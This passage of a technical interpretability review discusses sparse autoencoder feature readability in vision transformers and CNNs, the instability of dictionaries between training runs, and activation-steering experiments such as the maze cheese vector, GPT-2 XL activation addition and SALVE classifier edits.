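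In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility measures how well the description matches the feature's strongest image regions, according to CLIP, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are. Across both tasks, Colin and colleagues analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks. The localisation scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

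| Model | Training | Localisation | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

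All four foundation models scored lower on localisation, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B/16, the model of the same size trained on labels. People's confidence did not reliably reflect their understanding, since they were most confident about DINOv2 but worst at locating its features.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B/16's lead over the best foundation model shrank from about six points to less than two. Selecting features that matter for naming ImageNet classes may also have favoured the two label-trained models.

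Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability is unrelated to how well people understand its features, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at dividing an image into labelled regions was −0.77, which isn't significant with six models but isn't evidence that the two are unrelated either.

The best predictor of people's scores was how concentrated a feature's heatmap was. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the study measures this as

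H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the vector's length. With four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1. Models with more concentrated features scored higher on all three measures, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. Zimmermann and colleagues, however, had found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activations were and how well people understood it. They compared individual units, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for six models that also differed in other ways.

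The study included no convolutional network, so its results don't show which architecture's features are easier to read. Single positions in a ResNet's last stage reflect a broad area of the image, so a convolution's limited receptive field doesn't necessarily lead to more concentrated features. A fair comparison would need a ResNet or ConvNeXt trained on the same labels as the ViT and tested with the same autoencoder and tasks.

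### Scoring features with a language model

A language model can replace the human participants. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) used a captioning model to describe image patches that activate an SAE feature. A language model then inferred the feature's meaning from the captions and predicted its activation on patches from other images. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. These scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87 because there were only 14 images.

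For DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs, the average score was 0.28 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), 0.08 with one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and 0.43 with one that picks features one at a time. Replacing DINOv2 with a label-trained ViT or SigLIP usually made less difference than changing the autoencoder. The autoencoders also differed in sparsity, with about half of all features active in the ordinary SAE, 20% in the second and less than 1% in the third. An apparent difference between architectures could therefore easily be a difference between autoencoders.

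Most of the common proxies for interpretability did not correlate with this score. One of them, the monosemanticity score, was much lower for these patch-based autoencoders than for image-based ones in an earlier study. This may be because the monosemanticity score is based on similarity between images, and a patch feature for a texture such as fur can be active in photographs that otherwise have little in common.

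### Features that depend on distant patches

In a transformer, attention can bring in evidence for a feature from anywhere in the image. This can make localisation tests and labels based on active patches misleading, since both rely on the evidence being where the feature is active. Han and colleagues describe a feature in CLIP ViT-L/14 that they call "despair". In one photograph, it is most active on a patch of floor in the background, but the evidence comes from spilled pills elsewhere and a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the active patch might think that the feature detects floors.

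Han and colleagues traced a feature's activation back through the network to find which input patches contributed to it. To check the result, they started with a blank image and inserted the original patches one by one, starting with those that contributed most. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they inserted the most active patches first.

They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the few features that were active away from their evidence were active only on the class token. At layer 22, about 14% were active away from their evidence. These are subjective judgements about a single model, but we would expect the increase with depth as attention mixes more information.

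In the early layers of a convolutional network, each unit has a small receptive field, so the evidence for its feature lies within a small region of the input. In later layers, the evidence can be spread over a larger region, so researchers should trace it there too.

Ro and colleagues developed an automatic way to separate local features from global ones. For each of the five images that activate a feature most, they take two shifted crops, as in their test of outlier tokens. They map the feature's activation on the patches that both crops share and scale each map to sum to one. The contextual dependency score is the average distance that activation has to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid. On a shared grid of 13×13 patches, a feature that stays on the same patch scores 0, and one that moves five patches sideways scores 5/(13√2) ≈ 0.27.

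In three CLIP models, most features had low scores, but separate groups had high scores. Ro and colleagues then removed either the low-scoring or the high-scoring features and tested what remained with linear probes for classification, segmentation and depth. They conclude that the low-scoring features mainly carry fine spatial detail, while the high-scoring ones mainly carry information about the whole scene.

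The score measures movement, which isn't quite the same as dependence on distant patches. A global feature that is equally active on every patch would score zero, because its map doesn't change between crops. Running the same test on a convolutional network would help compare the architectures. If we shifted an image by 32 pixels, the features in ResNet-50's last stage should mostly move with the content, apart from effects near the border.

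### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can produce different dictionaries, so a readable feature may not appear again in the next run. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained autoencoders on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries scored only about 0.5 for stability, on a scale based on the cosine similarity between them.

The paper proposes a variant that builds each direction from averages of real activations, and reports that it is much more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the improvement largely to how the comparison was set up. The new variant starts every run with the same dictionary, while the ordinary autoencoders start with different ones. Its directions can also stay close to the mean of the data, and this shared offset raises their cosine similarities.

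Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each of their six models and counted a feature as stable if its cosine similarity with some direction in the new dictionary was above 0.5. This threshold is loose, since it allows the directions to be almost 60° apart, but it is well above chance. The best of 7,680 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.14. The share of stable features ranged from 50% in CLIP to 84% in DINOv2. Counting only stable features changed the localisation scores by at most 3.3 points, and both label-trained models still ranked above the foundation models. DINOv2 had the most stable features and the lowest localisation score, so a feature can be reproducible without being easy to understand.

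Studies of language models suggest what causes the instability. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur with a different seed, and that frequent features with a clear meaning are more stable than rare ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), training the autoencoder for longer did not remove the instability. The share of stable features fell sharply when the study used a GPT-2 with random weights, so stable features seem to reflect something the language model has learned.

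More data makes dictionaries more similar, but only slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million. An autoencoder trained on 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the one trained on 500 million. With 50 million, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same features.

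Ghosh and colleagues also cite a finding that unstable features tend to lie in subspaces that recur between runs. This can happen with a circular feature if one dictionary has directions every 45° around the circle and another has the same directions turned by 22.5°. The two dictionaries can reconstruct the feature equally well and span the same plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.93 with any direction in the other. In such cases, researchers can compare the subspaces that groups of features span instead of treating each direction as a separate discovery.

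## What happens when a vector is added to the activations

A dictionary direction can be easy to read and recur in every training run without having any effect on the network's output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations and observing the output. If features are directions that add up, adding one should change one property of the output, in proportion to the amount added, whatever the input. The edits to Othello-GPT, the Sokoban agent and Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking show that such changes can have the intended effect. But these predictions hold only partly in real networks, and the failures often depend on the vector's sign, its size or the input.

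### Where the vector goes

In a convolutional layer with C channels, an edit adds a vector v of C numbers at chosen grid positions:

h′[i, j, :] = h[i, j, :] + αv

In a transformer, it adds a vector of d numbers to chosen tokens:

x′_t = x_t + αv

The number α sets the strength. Both edits need a choice of positions, and in a convolutional layer that choice determines where in the image the feature is represented. Adding a "dog" vector at the top left of the grid represents a dog there, and adding it everywhere represents dogs all over the image. A 3×3 convolution then passes the change only to neighbouring positions. In a language model, a later attention layer can copy the change to any later token, so the choice of token affects the feature's meaning less.

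Researchers often compute an edit by running the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and subtracting the activations. In a convolutional layer, this gives a separate vector for every position. Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions, and a dog in the middle changes its values from all zeros to

(0, 0), (3, 1), (0, 0)

This difference contains both the channel vector for "dog", (3, 1), and the dog's location. Subtracting it from the activations for another image with a dog in the middle removes the dog. If the dog is on the right instead, the result is (0, 0), (−3, −1), (3, 1). The dog is still there, and the middle position now has negative values that the network may never produce by itself.

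### Removing the cheese from a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used this kind of difference to control a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The network moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes heads for that corner instead.

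Mini and colleagues chose a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels on a 16×16 grid. With the mouse at its starting square, they recorded the activations with and without cheese:

Δ = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

This "cheese vector" has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 numbers. They then subtracted the same vector wherever the mouse was in the maze. At the starting square, this must reproduce the activations without cheese, but it isn't guaranteed to give a sensible result at other squares.

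The subtraction reduced the median probability of a step towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, measured at forks where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right. The effect was often the same as hiding the cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result.

Adding Δ had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese. If Δ represented a general attraction to cheese, adding it should have strengthened that attraction. The result makes more sense if Δ represents the presence of cheese at a particular place, since the network already represents the visible cheese there.

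The limits on transfer support this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The game's 25×25 squares map onto a 16×16 grid of positions, so two squares are little more than one grid position. Δ might transfer further if it were shifted along with the cheese, since a convolution represents the same object in the same channels wherever it is.

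Mini and colleagues also computed a "top-right vector" by changing a maze so that the mouse could reach a point nearer the corner, then subtracting the original maze's activations. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away, which is the reverse of the pattern for the cheese vector. Alexander Turner, a co-author of the study, reports that the top-right vector works in a range of mazes. Despite these asymmetries, the two vectors can be combined. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

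### Moving the goal with one activation

Mini and colleagues inspected all 128 channels and found 11 whose activations track the cheese's location. Channel 55, for example, is positive where the cheese is. To test what these channels contribute, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but other information in them also matters a little.

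They also set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 at a chosen position, and the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the path to the top right. The experiment shows that the network uses the channel. But 5.5 is well outside the normal range (real cheese produces about 0.6), so the result doesn't establish that the channel's effect is proportional to its activation at ordinary strengths.

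To compare edits, Mini and colleagues calculated the probability of each correct step on the direct path to a target and took the geometric mean. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. Because the probabilities multiply, the chance of going straight to a target ten steps away is 1.3% with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. The mouse can still arrive after a wrong turn, so these figures understate how often it reaches the target. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

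The grid makes this kind of edit unusually simple, because moving the goal only requires changing a different entry of the same feature map, whereas editing a new square in Othello-GPT requires a new vector.

### Steering GPT-2 XL

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to text. Its method, activation addition, starts with two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researchers run the model on each prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other at one layer. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient c and add the result to the activations of a new prompt's first tokens at the same layer. The difference contains one vector for each token position in the short prompts, so, like the cheese vector, it is an array with positions, though usually a much smaller one.

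Most of the experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,600 coordinates per token. One experiment subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and added the difference to the model's activations on a neutral prompt. Without this edit, about 2% of the completions mentioned weddings. With the edit at layer 6, where it was most effective, more than 90% did. The edit also worked at the first layer, and it became less effective after layer 6.

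To check whether the wedding edit affected anything else, Turner and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. The edit lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and by 0.6% on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13.2% on the others. The edit also made almost no difference to the model's answers on a test of general knowledge, so its effect was fairly specific for this one topic.

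The effect also depends on which layer the vector comes from. In another experiment, researchers took the difference between the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, and adding it at that layer made completions angrier. Adding the difference between the two words' initial vectors at layer 20 had little or no effect. This may be partly because vectors in the first layers are much shorter, but the layers before layer 20 evidently also add something that makes the edit work.

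### Failures and side effects in language models

Some reasonable-looking edits failed. Adding the activations for "Love" minus those for a blank prompt did not soften a completion of "I hate you because", although "Love" minus "Hate" did. A longer wedding prompt with c = 100 produced broken sentences about weddings. Turner and colleagues tried several prompt pairs to find ones that worked. Their published examples show the most convincing of three completions, so the measurements are better evidence than the examples.

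They tested the love–hate contrast on two larger models, OPT and LLaMA-3, where the task was to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. In the table, success is the share of continuations that a classifier labelled with the new sentiment. Disfluency is the continuation's perplexity under a separate language model, so lower is better.

| Model | Intended change | Success, without → with edit | Disfluency, without → with edit |
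|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Positive to negative | 17.5% → 43.2% | 8.95 → 24.2 |
| OPT | Negative to positive | 44.5% → 56.4% | 9.38 → 20.95 |
| LLaMA-3 | Positive to negative | 13.8% → 26.8% | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| LLaMA-3 | Negative to positive | 41.7% → 66.9% | 6.09 → 15.2 |

The edit helped in all four cases, but it always made the text less fluent, and many reviews did not change sentiment. OPT gained more when the change was towards negative sentiment (26 percentage points, compared with 12 towards positive), while LLaMA-3 gained more towards positive (25, compared with 13 towards negative). A single sentiment axis with proportional effects would not by itself predict this reversal, although the models' different starting points may explain part of it.

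The effect on toxic text was smaller. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in LLaMA-3. Fluency fell slightly in LLaMA-3 and more in OPT. Turner and colleagues did not test whether steering affects reasoning. All these models are old or small by current standards, so we can't tell from these figures how reliably activation addition would steer a recent large model.

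The shape of a feature can also make the same vector affect different inputs differently. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* covers both the case where a concept lies on a straight line in the model's representations, so that adding a scaled vector works, and the case where it doesn't. On an evenly spaced circle of weekdays, for example, the vector that moves Monday forward to Tuesday would move Thursday back towards Wednesday, so steering around the circle needs a rotation.

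### Editing image generators

Vector edits were common in image generation before anyone used them on large language models. Turner and colleagues cite work from 2016 that added a smile to generated faces by moving along one direction. Diffusion models run in many steps, so they offer more places to add a vector, and the architecture affects where to add it.

Many diffusion models use a U-Net at each step. A U-Net shrinks its grid to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it, usually with attention layers among the convolutions. Kwon and colleagues (2022) edited the bottleneck and found that the same change to the activations had similar effects on different images. Shortcuts carry fine detail around the bottleneck, which may help an edit there change a face's expression without changing most of the picture.

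A standard diffusion transformer has no such bottleneck, because the number and width of its tokens stay the same at every layer. Researchers must instead choose which layer and tokens to edit, and each token's vector contains both coarse and fine information. In either architecture, an edit at one denoising step changes the input to the next, so doubling the vector may not double the change in the final image. U-Nets also contain attention, so comparing them with diffusion transformers would not isolate the effect of convolution.

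### The same edit in a ResNet and a vision transformer

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) provides a closer comparison, using a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on the same ten ImageNet classes. For each network, Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the vector passed to the classifier, which consists of 512 averaged channels in the ResNet and the 768 coordinates of the class token in the ViT. Both autoencoders learned features strongly associated with single classes.

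SALVE changes the classifier's weights permanently. Let w_ij be the weight from coordinate j to class i, and c_j the entry for coordinate j in the dictionary direction of the chosen feature. The new weight is

w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 ± α|c_j|)

with a plus sign to strengthen the feature and a minus sign to suppress it. In both networks, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other nine classes largely unaffected. In an image with both a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the ResNet's prediction from "church" to "golf ball".

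Flovik also tried ordinary steering on the ResNet, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and got much the same result. At this layer, such an edit must have a proportional effect on the class score. If d is the direction and β the strength, then

w · (h + βd) = w · h + β(w · d)

so the score changes by β(w · d) for every image. A ViT's linear classifier has the same property once it has received its input vector. The success of steering here therefore shows that the autoencoder found useful directions, but it says nothing about whether earlier layers respond linearly.

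Accuracy can still fall abruptly. Suppose an image has a score of 8 for "church" and 5 for "golf ball", and each unit of β lowers the church score by 1. The prediction stays the same until β reaches 3 and then switches. When Flovik increased α, accuracy on the suppressed class likewise was stable at first and then dropped sharply.

To measure how much an image depends on a feature, he calculated the strength at which the class score, without its constant term, falls to zero. For weak edits, this is approximately

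α_crit ≈ z / R, where z = Σ_j w_ij x_j and R = Σ_j |c_j| w_ij x_j

If two coordinates each contribute 2 to the score and c = (0.5, 0.1), then z = 4 and R = 1.2, so the estimate is 3.3. But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 2 and can't go lower, while the second doesn't reach zero until α = 10, so the true threshold is 10.

The conditions for the linear estimate held for most ResNet-18 samples but not for most ViT samples. Flovik suggests that the ViT's more curved representation is partly responsible. The example shows that the estimate can also fail in a linear classifier, because a feature has uneven weights across the coordinates. The two autoencoders also had different sparsity penalties, so the result is weak evidence that the ViT's representation is more curved.

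Ten autoencoders trained with different random seeds learned different dictionaries for the ResNet, but suppressing the main church feature gave nearly identical curves. The batch size used to fine-tune the network made a larger difference. Flovik could reduce accuracy on every class to almost zero when each batch had 8 to 16 images, but on only some classes when it had 64 to 128. Because training affects the results this much, one ResNet and one ViT are too few to tell whether either architecture is easier to edit.

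The edits weren't always specific to one class. Suppressing a "tower" feature in the ResNet reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, had little effect on churches, and slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, features overlapped more between classes, and strong edits had more side effects. Steering with the same features gave similar results, so Flovik attributes the side effects more to the dictionary than to the editing method.

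### Stable regions

Edits in earlier layers pass through many nonlinear steps before they reach the output. One way to study their combined effect is to take the activations h_A and h_B that a transformer produces at the same layer for two texts, and give the later layers a mixture:

h(s) = (1 − s)h_A + s h_B

Researchers who gradually changed the activations in language models found stable regions, where small changes to the residual stream hardly affect the output. At the border between two regions, a small change has a large effect, so the output does not change in proportion to the activations. The regions seem to correspond to differences in meaning. They emerge during training and become more distinct with further training and in larger models.

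An effect that looks out of proportion to the size of the added vector could partly reflect how researchers measure the output. Equal steps in the log-odds of a word produce unequal steps in its probability. Log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Even a linear effect on the log-odds would therefore look flat at both ends and steep in the middle when plotted as probability. A test of proportionality should measure the log-odds as well.

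Stable regions would explain why steering needs a well-chosen coefficient. A small addition stays inside the region and does little, a larger one crosses the border, and a very large one can take the activation outside the range the model can handle. Stable regions also limit what we can learn from gradients. Inside a stable region, Kim and colleagues' concept score could be close to zero even for a direction that would change the answer completely at the border. Stable regions could also make superposition less harmful, because weak interference between features would have little effect on the output.

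Averaging over prompts can hide the threshold at which each one responds to steering. Suppose a model's responses to five prompts switch to a new topic at steering strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The share that has switched rises by 20 percentage points with each unit of strength, which looks like a proportional effect, although each response changes abruptly. Researchers need to plot the results for each prompt separately to distinguish a gradual effect from a spread of thresholds.

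ReLUs are at least one reason a convolutional network can stop responding as an edit gets larger. Once the edit has pushed a channel below zero, subtracting more doesn't change the input to a later layer that receives the channel through a ReLU. In the maze network, a shortcut also carries the negative values past the next block, so they can still have an effect further on. Researchers could test whether convolution and attention lead to different stable regions by mixing activations in the same way in a ConvNeXt and a ViT with equal widths and the same training, then comparing how sharply their class scores change.
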